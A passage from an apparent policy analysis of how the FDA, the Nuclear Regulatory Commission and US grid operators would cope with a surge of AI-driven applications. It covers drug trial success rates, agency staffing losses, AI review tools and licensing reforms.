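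Taking a drug from discovery to approval can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Human trials take about nine of those years. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* puts the recent median time to approval at 8 months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones. That leaves roughly five or six years for discovery and laboratory work. The table uses 5.5 years for that stage and 10 months for FDA review.

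| Years spent on | Today | Instant discovery | Instant review | Trials twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory work | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Human trials | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Final review | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 15.3 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 10.8 |
| Time saved | | 36% | 5% | 29% |

Instant discovery would save about a third of the total time, while instant review would save only ten months. The estimate of a third is too high, because a company with a perfect design would still have to test the drug in animals and manufacture enough of it for a trial.

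A drug's trials took 10 years from start to finish in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The increase, about 13 months, is longer than the FDA's whole review of a typical drug. IQVIA (2026), whose business includes running trials, blames slow enrolment, longer trials and gaps between trials. The FDA can do little to shorten a gap if the company is still deciding whether to continue.

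Most drugs fail during development. About half have historically passed phase 1, and about 40% of those that reach phase 2 pass it, according to ProMarket. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* puts the overall success rate at 10.8%. These figures imply that about 54% of the drugs that pass phase 2 get through the remaining stages (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.54 ≈ 0.108).

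The FDA rejects relatively few of the drugs that reach its final review. American Action Forum counted 157 rejection letters for new drugs over a decade in which the agency approved about 560. A company that receives a rejection letter can fix the problem and apply again.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The most advanced candidate is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. The same source reports that Insilico registered a phase 3 trial of rentosertib in July and that another company, Generate, began phase 3 trials of its drug GB-0895 in December 2025.

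Fortune (2025) reported that investors had put more than $18 billion into over 200 companies that promised to speed up drug development with AI, and that 75 of the resulting drugs or vaccines had entered trials. Some have already failed. Recursion, one of the best-known companies, shelved three drugs in May 2025 to save money. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the treatment got no further than an early trial.

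AI-designed drugs have done unusually well in phase 1 trials. ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules, in which 80 to 90% passed. In phase 2, their success rate fell to about 40%, which is typical. The sample is small, so these rates are uncertain. If 21 of 24 drugs passed phase 1, for example, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 97%.

A separate analysis found much the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-assisted drugs at small companies passed phase 1, well above the rate for other drugs at similar companies. The AI-assisted drugs did about as well as the others in phase 2, but too few had finished phase 3 to judge.

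It makes sense that AI would help more in phase 1. Roland found that companies mostly use AI to design molecules for targets biologists already know. A better-designed molecule may be less toxic, but it won't help patients if the target has little to do with their disease. Companies may also have chosen safer targets for their first AI projects, in which case some of the advantage would come from that choice rather than from AI.

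Even if only phase 1 results improved, the FDA would receive more applications for approval. If the phase 1 pass rate rose from 50% to between 75% and 85% and nothing else changed, the share of drugs reaching the market would rise from about 11% to between 16% and 18%. The same number of trials would then produce 50% to 70% more successful drugs.

So far, applications to the FDA to start drug trials have risen only slightly. Its drug centre received 1,855 in 2024 and 1,960 in 2025, a rise of 6%, according to the two annual editions of the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. Applications from companies, rather than researchers, rose from 1,139 to 1,210, according to the FDA's 2025 count. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives a broader count of more than 3,000, which the agency calls comparable with recent years. These totals can't show how many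 of the drugs AI helped to design, but they rule out a surge in applications by the end of 2025.

### Where ten times as many candidates would go

If AI gave companies ten times as many drugs worth testing, the FDA would first notice it in companies' applications to start trials, which would rise from about 1,200 a year to 12,000. A company may begin a trial 30 days after applying unless the agency objects, much as new drugs were approved by default before 1962.

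Because of the 30-day rule, these applications can't form an ordinary backlog. An overloaded FDA would have to read each one less carefully or order more companies to wait, which it calls a clinical hold. Holds would protect volunteers but create a queue of held applications. In fiscal 2025, companies sent the FDA 239 responses to clinical holds. Of those then due for an answer, the agency answered 89% within 30 days, just short of its 90% goal.

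Trials would run short of patients next. Suppose 1,000 drugs start trials each year, and each needs 50 volunteers in phase 1, 200 in phase 2 and 2,000 in phase 3.

| | Volunteers if 50% of drugs pass phase 1 | Volunteers if 85% pass phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 100,000 | 170,000 |
| Phase 3 | 400,000 | 680,000 |
| Total | 550,000 | 900,000 |

Ten times as many drugs would need 5.5 million volunteers a year at today's success rates. If AI kept improving results only in phase 1, they would need 9 million, because more drugs would reach the larger trials before failing. Companies already struggle to find enough patients, and the average time to enrol them rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials describes hospital staff facing more complicated trials, often without extra capacity.

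The shortage of trial volunteers would keep many AI-designed drugs from reaching the FDA. If hospitals could find only twice as many volunteers as they do now, only about twice as many drugs could finish their trials, no matter how many drugs companies wanted to test. The rest would wait for patients, or their makers would drop them. More drugs would reach the FDA if companies ran smaller trials, moved them abroad or sought accelerated approval based on early signs of benefit.

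The wave would reach the final review last, probably years after it reached the first stage. According to the FDA, reviewing an application for an entirely new drug takes an average of 7,849 staff hours. The agency received 75 such applications in fiscal 2025. At its standard 2,080 hours per person per year, reviewing them took the equivalent of about 283 people working full-time for a year. Ten times as many applications would take about 2,830 people, or roughly 2,550 more.

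Those 283 people are about 4% of the FDA's prescription-drug programme, which had the equivalent of some 7,400 full-time staff (total cost divided by average cost per employee). The others advise companies, review trial plans, check changes to factories, monitor drugs already on sale and provide support. A tenfold rise in drug candidates would add to much of this work long before the new drugs reached a final review.

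The FDA would have at least some warning, because it authorizes clinical trials and can see roughly how many drugs might come up for approval several years later. NIST had no such warning of the flaws that AI tools found in 2026.

### Fewer staff, the same deadlines

The FDA would meet the wave with a smaller staff. The health department announced in April 2025 that it would lay off about 3,500 FDA employees, as RAPS, an association of people who work in regulation, reported. Others retired early. FDA's *Net Hiring Data* gives the results for the two centres that review medicines:

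| | October 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug centre | 6,044 | 4,951 | 4,888 |
| Biologics centre (vaccines, gene therapies and similar products) | 1,373 | 1,149 | 1,122 |

The drug centre lost 18% of its staff in a year and the biologics centre lost 16%. The drug centre hired 126 people that year, down from 546 the year before. Hiring picked up in early 2026, but more people still left than joined, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*.

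PharmaVoice reported that the FDA had about 2,200 open positions in July 2026. In November it still had more than 1,000, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

Hiring was a bigger obstacle than money. The FDA collected $1.46 billion in drug user fees in fiscal 2025, spent $1.36 billion and carried over $414 million. It had promised the industry 352 extra hires by 2027, but made only 24 of them in fiscal 2025, down from 100 the year before. In a surge, higher fees would help only if suitable people wanted the jobs. Elizabeth Jungman, a lawyer who once worked at the FDA, told PharmaVoice that hiring managers no longer get the applicants they used to, partly because the jobs now look less secure.

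The FDA's leadership has also kept changing. Martin Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026, and an acting commissioner took over. President Trump nominated Heidi Overton in August, but the Senate had not confirmed her by mid-November. On 1 December, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another temporary appointment. Some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term. The FDA did name permanent leaders for three of its product centres in September, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

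Despite all this, the agency has mostly kept to its deadlines. It met all ten of its goals for applications received in fiscal 2024. Preliminary figures for 2025 show that it met eight of ten and missed the other two because of one late decision each. The drug centre approved 46 new drugs in 2025, 44 of them on time. It had approved another 24 by 7 July 2026, compared with 19 at the same point in 2025, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Mid-Year Review* (2026).

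Jungman suspects that overworked staff sometimes reject applications to gain time, since a rejection meets the deadline as well as an approval does. The evidence so far is mostly against this. The FDA approved 56% of the standard applications received in fiscal 2023 at the first attempt, and 68% of those received in fiscal 2024. The share for priority drugs hardly changed.

The damage is clearer in the FDA's advice to companies. The agency aims to schedule 90% of its meetings on time, but in fiscal 2025 it did so for only 83% of one common type, which companies often use to discuss their plans before a trial or an application. BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025) reported that departures were slowing the agency's responses and making its advice on early and mid-stage drugs less useful, with small companies affected most. Most of its sources asked to remain anonymous,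 and all of them had drugs or clients at stake, but the meeting figures support their complaint.

The FDA has therefore protected the last stage of its work better than the early stages, where a wave of AI-designed drugs would arrive first. Its performance goals don't cover the review of applications to start trials. The staff who retired would also have been especially useful in a surge of unfamiliar products. Jungman described them as the people who could work out how to proceed with an application that didn't fit an existing pattern.

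### Elsa and the pilot schemes

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language model that helps them read, write and summarise documents. IntuitionLabs cites press reports that early users found it inaccurate and that it had "made up nonexistent studies". A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up, but the checking uses up some of the time the tool saved. Reviewers are less likely to notice when a summary leaves out a real side effect.

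Those complaints date from Elsa's first months, and language models have improved a lot since then. Staff also appear to be using AI for real work, though this is one outsider's impression. Jodi Scott, a lawyer who advises companies, told PharmaVoice that the FDA uses AI to manage workloads and in inspections, where it often identifies problem files more reliably than a human auditor.

The FDA could test Elsa more directly by giving it old applications and checking whether it finds the problems the original reviewers found. But even if AI halved the work of every review, the agency could handle only twice as many applications, not ten times as many.

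The FDA has also tried to speed up specific stages. On 15 September 2026, it launched a scheme that pairs drug companies with research institutions to get drugs into human trials sooner, according to Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*. The scheme is part of Operation Trialblazer, a government plan to help American drug research compete with China's.

The scheme targets the right stage for a surge, but faster FDA review could save only a little time, since the agency already has only 30 days to object. Better advice could save more by helping companies avoid unnecessary laboratory work. The headline of Bilodeau (2026), *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, suggests that much of the delay has other causes. The scheme could also worsen the shortage of volunteers by starting more trials that compete for the same patients.

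The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher is meant to cut the final review from 10–12 months to one or two for chosen drugs. The first approval under it was for an old antibiotic that its maker wanted to relaunch. Critics have called the choice of drugs political, and Jungman doubts that the programme will survive in its current form. A voucher saves at most about 11 months of a 15-year process, and if reviewers set other work aside to meet the shorter deadline, other companies wait longer.

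The "plausible mechanism" route addresses a mismatch between the FDA's rules and treatments made for a single patient. Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the biologics centre, proposed it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2025. Their main example was a baby with a rare metabolic disease, whose doctors had designed a gene-editing treatment for his particular mutation. Nobody could run an ordinary trial of it, because no other patient needed exactly the same treatment.

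Under the proposal, the developer would show that the treatment had reached its target and that the patient had done better than people with the disease usually do. After several successes in a row with treatments made the same way, the FDA could approve the product. This standard is reasonable when the disease has a known cause and almost always gets worse without treatment. Such results would be much weaker evidence for depression or back pain, where many patients improve anyway.

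If AI made it easy to design thousands of such treatments, the FDA would need to approve the method of making them, because it could not review every version in full. It would also have to make clear what its official policy is. Jungman said companies struggle to tell whether a journal article by FDA leaders is policy or just their opinion. Makary and Prasad have both since left the agency.

### How much evidence to require

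Human trials take up most of the time in drug development, so requiring fewer or smaller ones could save the most time. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Epstein and Niazi suggest that the FDA should state what uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve. They say the agency should accept laboratory data or a small study if either can resolve it, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can.

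How much a clinical trial adds depends on the drug. A biosimilar is a near copy of a complex medicine already on sale. Chemists can compare the two in such detail that another trial of whether the copy works may add very little. A trial matters far more for an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tried in people. A computer may predict that the drug will work, but only a trial can show whether patients decline more slowly.

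Niazi develops biological drugs himself, so he might gain from lighter rules for biosimilars. His argument is still sound, and the FDA could use it to triage applications in a surge. The tenth drug against a well-understood target would need less new evidence than the first drug against an unknown one. Epstein and Niazi would also require companies to test their AI models against results from real patients instead of other models, and to show reviewers the data and assumptions behind their models.

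FDA reviewers would find it hard to decide what is still uncertain about each drug. Companies will tend to say they have already resolved the uncertainty with their models, and the agency would need experienced reviewers to judge hundreds of such claims. It has been losing those reviewers.

Tabarrok's more basic objection is that a trial's average result is a poor guide to how a drug will affect any one patient. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain cancer die within five years. A new drug cuts this to 10% for the one patient in ten who has a particular mutation and does nothing for the others. Across all patients, the death rate falls only from 40% to 37%.

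A trial open to everyone would need about 8,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If it succeeded, doctors might give the drug to nine people who couldn't benefit for every one who could. Tabarrok is right that the trial's average result would be a poor guide to treatment.

But if doctors can identify the mutation, they can run a randomised trial only on patients who have it. The trial would then need about 60 people, found by screening about 600. Better diagnosis makes randomised trials much smaller, which is a good reason to keep using these trials. A large trial can also show which patients a drug helps, in addition to its average effect, as RECOVERY did for dexamethasone.

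AI's record so far also supports keeping the trials. About six in ten AI-designed drugs that reach phase 2 fail there, even though their designers had good reasons to expect them to work. At the usual success rates, only about 22 in every 100 drugs that pass phase 1 would get through the remaining trials and review (0.4 × 0.54 ≈ 0.22). The other 78 would not all be useless, because companies drop some drugs for business reasons. But if the FDA had approved all 100 straight after phase 1 on the basis of a computer's prediction, many patients would have taken drugs that didn't work, and without a comparison group their doctors might not have found out.

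The case for relaxing the rules will get stronger if AI-designed drugs start to succeed in phase 2. If 90% of them passed, a model's prediction would be good evidence that a drug works, and the FDA could reasonably ask for smaller trials. The agency can track the pass rate as results come in, so it doesn't have to decide now how far to trust the models.

### Europe and China

Other regulators could review some of the drugs that the FDA was too busy to handle, but their official time limits are not much shorter. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to assess a new drug, but the clock stops while the company answers questions, and the European Commission then makes the final decision. China's regulator has 200 working days for a standard drug and 130 for a priority one. In 2025, the FDA's drug centre approved 46 new drugs, 32 of which had not yet been approved anywhere else.

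China's advantage is in the number of drugs its companies are testing. ITIF (2024) reproduced figures on where the companies that start trials have their headquarters:

| Headquarters | Share of trials started in 2013 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 37% | 34% |
| Europe | 38% | 23% |
| China | 3% | 28% |

The speed at which regulators permit trials can't explain this shift by itself. The FDA has 30 calendar days to object to a trial. China's regulator normally has 60 working days, though China cut this to 30 working days for some innovative drugs in 2025. Costs, the supply of patients and the growth of China's drug industry probably matter more. American officials still think they can improve trial permission. In August 2026 the acting head of the FDA's biologics centre proposed changes to make America more attractive for early research, according to RAPS.

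China's drug regulator also faced a backlog, with about 22,000 applications waiting in 2015. It hired several hundred reviewers and ordered companies to recheck the trial data behind more than 1,600 applications, warning of penalties for fraud. Companies withdrew most of these applications, and by the end of 2017 the total backlog had fallen to about 4,000.

An agency can clear a backlog quickly when many of the applications are weak, as the American patent office found with patent applications on gene fragments. A backlog of good AI-designed drugs would be much harder to clear, because companies would have no reason to withdraw their applications.

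If AI produced a surge of new drugs in China first, many of them would probably be submitted to the FDA too, adding to its work, because Chinese companies want to sell their drugs to Americans. In 2025 the FDA approved a lung cancer drug from Dizal, a company in Jiangsu, after a review of just under eight months.

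## Reactor licensing and grid connection today

A new American power plant usually has to wait for permission to connect to the grid, and a nuclear plant also has to wait for a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The federal government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to supply AI data centres, so it has a strong reason to shorten both waits.

### The steps of a reactor licence

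A company can still use the two-step process of the 1960s, in which it gets a construction permit first and an operating licence later. It can instead apply for a combined licence that covers both, which requires a more complete design at the start. The NRC can also approve a site or a standard design in advance, and later applicants can rely on that approval.

Before applying, many companies send the NRC reports on single topics, such as how a reactor would behave if its cooling failed. When the application arrives, the staff spend several weeks checking that it is complete enough to review, and then publish a schedule. They evaluate the plant's safety and its environmental effects at the same time. The committee of outside experts that reviewed applications in the 1960s still does so. For a construction permit, the commissioners then hold a mandatory hearing and make the final decision.

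President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the NRC to set time limits for its final decisions: 18 months for a new reactor and one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. The clock may stop only if the applicant is at fault.

The order counts time from "the first required step in the regulatory process". The NRC's published schedules usually run from the day the staff accept an application to the day they finish the safety evaluation, so they leave out the acceptance check and the final hearing. The table shows these schedules for cases under way in mid-2026, as listed in the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026).

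| Project | Request | Accepted | Months to final safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Mott, Texas | Construction permit for four gas-cooled reactors | May 2025 | 18 (expected) |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | Construction permit for one small water-cooled reactor | July 2025 | 11.5 (actual) |
| Belews Creek, North Carolina | Early approval of a site | February 2026 | 15 (expected) |
| Palisades, Michigan | Permission for early construction work on two small reactors | February 2026 | 13 (expected) |
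| AP1000 | Renewal of an approved design | April 2026 | 4 (expected) |
| University of Illinois | Construction permit for a research microreactor | May 2026 | 16 (expected) |
| Eden, New Mexico | Construction permit for a reactor that makes medical isotopes | June 2026 | 16 (expected) |

Long Mott's owner applied at the end of March 2025, so its 18 months come to about 20 when counted from the application, plus the time for the hearing and the decision. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that licensing approvals used to take several years, so this is still fast.

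By June 2026 the NRC had not yet written the 18-month deadline into its regulations, but it had set a cap, effective October 2026, on the fees it charges for reviews that end in a safety evaluation. According to the executive order, hourly billing rewarded delay. The cap penalizes slow work, because the applicant pays nothing for hours beyond it and the NRC has to find the money elsewhere. Unusual designs are the most likely to exceed the cap, and a surge of invention would bring more of them.

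### Fewer staff for more applications

In September 2026, GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the NRC expected a big increase in applications for advanced reactors, meaning designs that differ from the large water-cooled plants now in use. Over the two years to June 2026, the agency lost about 500 more employees than it hired, mostly through voluntary retirement. In the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, it hired 72 people and 357 left.

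Those who left were often the hardest to replace. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost many "senior executives and subject matter experts", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). Crowell expected interns and fellows to replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs in fiscal 2027, or about 8% of the NRC's projected staffing for 2026.

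In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress let the NRC hire people directly, pay them more and give them bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had used only the bonuses, paying $335,000 in total to 18 employees. NRC officials told GAO that they first needed to finish a reorganisation and work out which skills the agency lacked. The planning tool for identifying those skills was late, and the NRC now expects it by the end of 2026. GAO also found that the agency had no measures for judging whether the new powers were helping it hire or keep staff.

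The NRC has some reason to be cautious about hiring for a wave of applications, since it may end up paying for idle reviewers if the wave doesn't come. After Congress gave nuclear power new tax incentives in 2005, the agency's staff grew by 28% in six years, from 3,100 to nearly 4,000, according to Government Executive (2017). Cheap natural gas and the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan then undercut the expected boom. Now the NRC is shrinking even though it expects more work.

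The NRC also has a poor record of fixing known problems. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations GAO had marked as priorities in May 2025. Licensing advanced reactors was one of the areas GAO thought needed prompt attention.

### Reviews that finished early

Despite the losses, the NRC has sped up. Its staff finished the Clinch River safety evaluation in June 2026, about five months ahead of the original schedule, and the Long Mott environmental review six weeks early. NRC (2026) reported that the environmental review of a nuclear fuel plant used 40% fewer resources, though the meaning of that figure depends on the agency's baseline.

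NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* describes a reduction of at least 15% in the time and resources for a review. This is a target, because the agency applies the cut to the estimates it publishes when it accepts an application. Only finished reviews can show whether the staff met the target.

There are few finished reviews, so one fast case like Clinch River can change the average a lot. The NRC completed no new-reactor cases of the kind it tracks for Congress in five of the nine quarters from April 2024 to June 2026. An agency that handles a few applications quickly might still struggle with 30 at once.

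### What AI does in the reviews

The NRC's main AI tool is SimplifAI, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model that answers employees' questions from the agency's documents. It has been available since August 2025, and staff are trying it on an application for a uranium enrichment plant. They also use Microsoft's Copilot to find precedents and compare documents. In 2026, the NRC plans to use AI to check whether applications are complete.

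In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). This is plausible, since reviewers spend a lot of time searching old files. But the NRC was reorganising and changing its schedules at the same time, so shorter reviews don't by themselves show how much time AI saved. Three months earlier, Sall had described most of the agency's AI projects as pilots, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The Clinch River review was already eight months old by then, so AI probably accounts for only part of the five months saved there.

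People developing these tools have made larger estimates. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, estimated that one system could cut the time for a nuclear review by 65% and the labour by up to 77%. These are forecasts, and Dave notes that industry and government would first have to adopt the system.

The most concrete test of AI in nuclear licensing was in drafting the documents that applicants submit to the NRC for review. The Department of Energy and its partners gave an AI tool the safety documents for a generic gas-cooled reactor and had it write one chapter of a licence application. The tool produced 208 pages in about a day, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The department estimated that a team would normally need four to six weeks.

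An expert who read the chapter thought it was about as good as a normal first draft, so people still had to check and revise what the tool had produced in a day. The tool also sometimes confused a reactor's safety limits with its operating ranges. For example, a reactor might normally run at 600 degrees and have a safety limit of 750. A document that listed 750 as a normal operating temperature would leave no margin for error, and a tired reviewer might miss the mistake in 208 pages of fluent text.

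In the test, drafting took one working day instead of 20 to 30, but review was no faster. The number of applications would probably not rise nearly as much as drafting speed, since a company needs billions of dollars and a site before a large reactor is worth applying for. But applications could become longer, and applicants could answer the staff's questions within hours and then wait for the staff to read the answers.

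AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects to using language models to write licensing documents. It also warns of conflicts of interest, because AI companies are investing in the nuclear companies that would power their data centres. Testing could partly address the first objection. Slides published by the NRC describe a plan for experts at Idaho National Laboratory to question AI-written documents as a regulator would and measure their error rates, which would be more useful than another estimate of hours saved.

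### Rewriting the rules

Executive Order 14300 also told the NRC to revise all its regulations by November 2026. The agency will miss that date. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters in September that the work would continue "well into next year". By early July the NRC had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. The NRC has also proposed narrower environmental reviews and changes to a rule that protects people from radiation.

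Scientists disagree about the reasoning behind the radiation change. The NRC has assumed that any dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size, so companies have to reduce doses as far as is reasonable. The order calls this model unsound and asks the agency to consider fixed limits instead. A fixed limit would be easier to check, because reviewers would no longer have to judge whether a company could reasonably have done more. But if the NRC's model is right, doses just below the limit would still cause some cancers.

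Other parts of the overhaul address the mismatch between old rules and new designs. The NRC wrote most of its old rules for large water-cooled reactors, so a company with a different design had to explain why many of them did not apply. A new set of rules, called Part 53, took effect in April 2026 and can apply to any reactor technology. In May the agency proposed another set for microreactors, very small reactors that companies hope to build in factories.

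The microreactor rules could do more than any hiring programme to prepare the agency for a surge, because they would let it license many identical reactors quickly. Suppose that reviewing a design takes 20,000 staff hours and reviewing each site takes 3,000. Reviewing 100 reactors from scratch would take 2.3 million hours. If the staff reviewed the shared design only once, they would need 320,000 hours, about a seventh as many, and could examine the design just as closely. But any design flaw they missed would be in all 100 reactors.

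The order also cuts the committee of outside experts to the legal minimum and requires it to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The 1965 panel gave similar advice. This approach makes sense for the tenth copy of a reactor, but it would have been riskier for the third reactor at Dresden, which also looked like a routine copy.

### Reusing the government's test data

In October 2026 the NRC finished its first major change to reactor rules under the order. Applicants may now support a commercial application with data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has built and tested. They must identify any differences between the tested reactor and the proposed one in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026).

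In principle, this is a good way to save time. The government has already paid for the tests, and a real machine provides better evidence than a calculation. The Atomic Energy Commission had no such evidence on emergency cooling when it licensed the large reactors of the 1960s.

The agency received 136 comments on the proposal. Supporters included the Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. Some supporters called the traditional route slow and expensive. Opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York. They worried that military secrecy could keep data from the public, and that the two departments' standards for risk and containment differ from those for commercial plants (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*).

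The NRC replied that applicants must still meet every existing requirement and that the rule does not let the agency skip its independent review. It added a passage to make this clear. That wording is more cautious than the executive order, which told the NRC to look only at new risks, not those the departments had already addressed.

The rule's effect will depend on what reviewers do when they doubt another department's conclusion. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC confronts "unprecedented position"* (July 2025) cited press reports of a meeting that May between NRC leaders and a representative of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The representative reportedly said the NRC would be expected to approve projects the two departments had already approved. If staff believe that, they have little reason to examine the data closely, even if the rule allows it.

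The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, wrote in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. One of its reasons was that the agency must now get White House approval for changes in regulation. Nieh rejected the charge, telling Reuters that the NRC still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. That promise will face its first real test when a politically favoured project is about to miss its deadline.

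### Efficiency, easier cases or thinner review

There are three plausible explanations for the faster reviews, and Clinch River shows how hard it is to separate them. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), from the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, credits better working methods and argues that the NRC has cut review times without becoming less diligent. For example, NRC staff now draft their safety findings early in a review, so they find gaps sooner.

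But Clinch River was also an easier case than most. The NRC had approved the site for small reactors in 2019, so the new environmental statement only had to supplement an earlier one. Canada's regulator had licensed construction of the same type of reactor in April 2025. The schedule for Long Mott, which has a less familiar gas-cooled design, is about six months longer.

Less thorough review is the hardest explanation to test. The loss of experienced staff and the fee cap make it a reasonable worry, but neither is evidence that reviewers missed anything at Clinch River. At a hearing in May, some senators raised the possibility of skipped steps, as FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026) reports. The transcript, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026), includes an opening statement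 with the opposite view, that the NRC could handle more licensing work faster and with fewer staff.

The NRC could settle much of this by publishing the hours its staff spend on each part of a review. If staff spent less time searching for documents but just as much on emergency cooling, that would suggest the reviews had become more efficient. The NRC could also report how many questions staff asked and how many of the answers led to a design change. A drop in questions alone would be ambiguous, because better applications need fewer questions.

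A more direct check would be to have a second team review one chapter of a finished case without seeing the first team's conclusions. If the second team kept finding serious problems that the first had missed, that would show the reviews were not thorough enough. The NRC would have to spare some experienced staff for this, but it could start immediately. Benson's method of counting safety events at running reactors would take a decade or more to produce results, because nobody has built these plants yet.

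The rule changes complicate the comparison. If the NRC stops requiring some analysis, staff can review everything that remains as carefully as before and still finish sooner. Whether that makes a reactor less safe depends on whether the analysis was useful, which we can't tell from staff hours.

### Why a power plant needs a grid study

A plant that has its licence, or doesn't need one, still has to connect to the grid. Electricity from a new plant spreads over every available path, so it can overload a line many miles away. Before agreeing to a connection, engineers at the grid operator simulate the network with the plant running. They check whether any line would overheat, whether voltages would stay within limits and whether the equipment could handle a fault. They then work out what upgrades the plant needs and how much they would cost.

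Grid operators traditionally studied applications in the order they arrived, assuming that every plant earlier in the queue would be built. Suppose a line has room for 300 more megawatts. The first applicant, a 300-megawatt solar farm, can connect without an upgrade to the line, but a second farm of the same size would need an $80 million upgrade. If the first developer drops out, the second no longer needs the upgrade, but engineers have to redo the second farm's study and perhaps the studies of every plant behind it.

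This worked well enough while most applicants were building a few large gas or coal plants. Then solar panels and batteries became much cheaper, and developers could plan projects on almost any suitable field near a power line. Applying was cheap, and developers often couldn't find out what a connection would cost without applying, so it made sense to request connections at five sites and build only at the cheapest. Engineers then had to do five studies for each plant built, and the developer was likely to withdraw four of the requests, disrupting the studies of projects behind them in the queue.

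In one application window in 2023, California's grid operator received requests to connect more than 300 gigawatts, about six times the highest demand its grid had ever met. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts waiting to connect nationwide at the end of 2024, compared with roughly 1,300 gigawatts at all existing American power plants. About four-fifths of the waiting capacity was solar or batteries.

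Most of these projects will never be built. Of the capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2019, only about 13% was running by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn about 77%. The typical wait from request to operation rose from less than two years for plants completed in the early 2000s to more than four for recent ones. The studies account for only part of that wait, because it also includes construction and some developers ask to be connected later.

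### Grouped studies and readiness tests

In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates most of the country's transmission, ordered grid operators to start studying plants in groups and dividing the cost of shared upgrades among the plants in each group. Developers must show control of the land, put down larger deposits and, in many cases, pay a penalty if they withdraw. The commission can also fine grid operators for late studies. Previously, they only had to make reasonable efforts to finish on time.

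Grouping requests saves work because one simulation covers many plants. The deposits and penalties address a larger problem: a request used to cost the developer much less than it cost everyone else. Like the patent office's requirement that a gene have a real use, they reduce the number of weak applications before anyone has to study them. Unlike that requirement, they still let a rich developer make a speculative request, and they may exclude a small company that has a good project but can't raise the deposit.

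The national queue shrank by about 12% in 2024. This is encouraging but doesn't yet prove the reform works, because several large grid operators had stopped accepting new requests while they cleared old ones. And nobody will know for years how many plants from the new groups get built.

Clearing the studies doesn't guarantee that a power plant gets built either. By 2025 PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, had cleared more than 40 gigawatts of projects that developers had not yet built. Many were waiting for local permits, finance or equipment, and if PJM had studied the projects twice as fast, most would have started that wait sooner.

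AI should help more with grid studies than with drug trials, since grid studies are already mostly computer simulation. PJM and Google announced a project in April 2025 to use AI for these studies. But AI could also help developers find thousands of promising sites and prepare connection requests. Grid operators would then depend on deposits to limit the number of requests, because new plants can't connect any faster than crews can build lines and transformers.

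### The lighter rules for fusion

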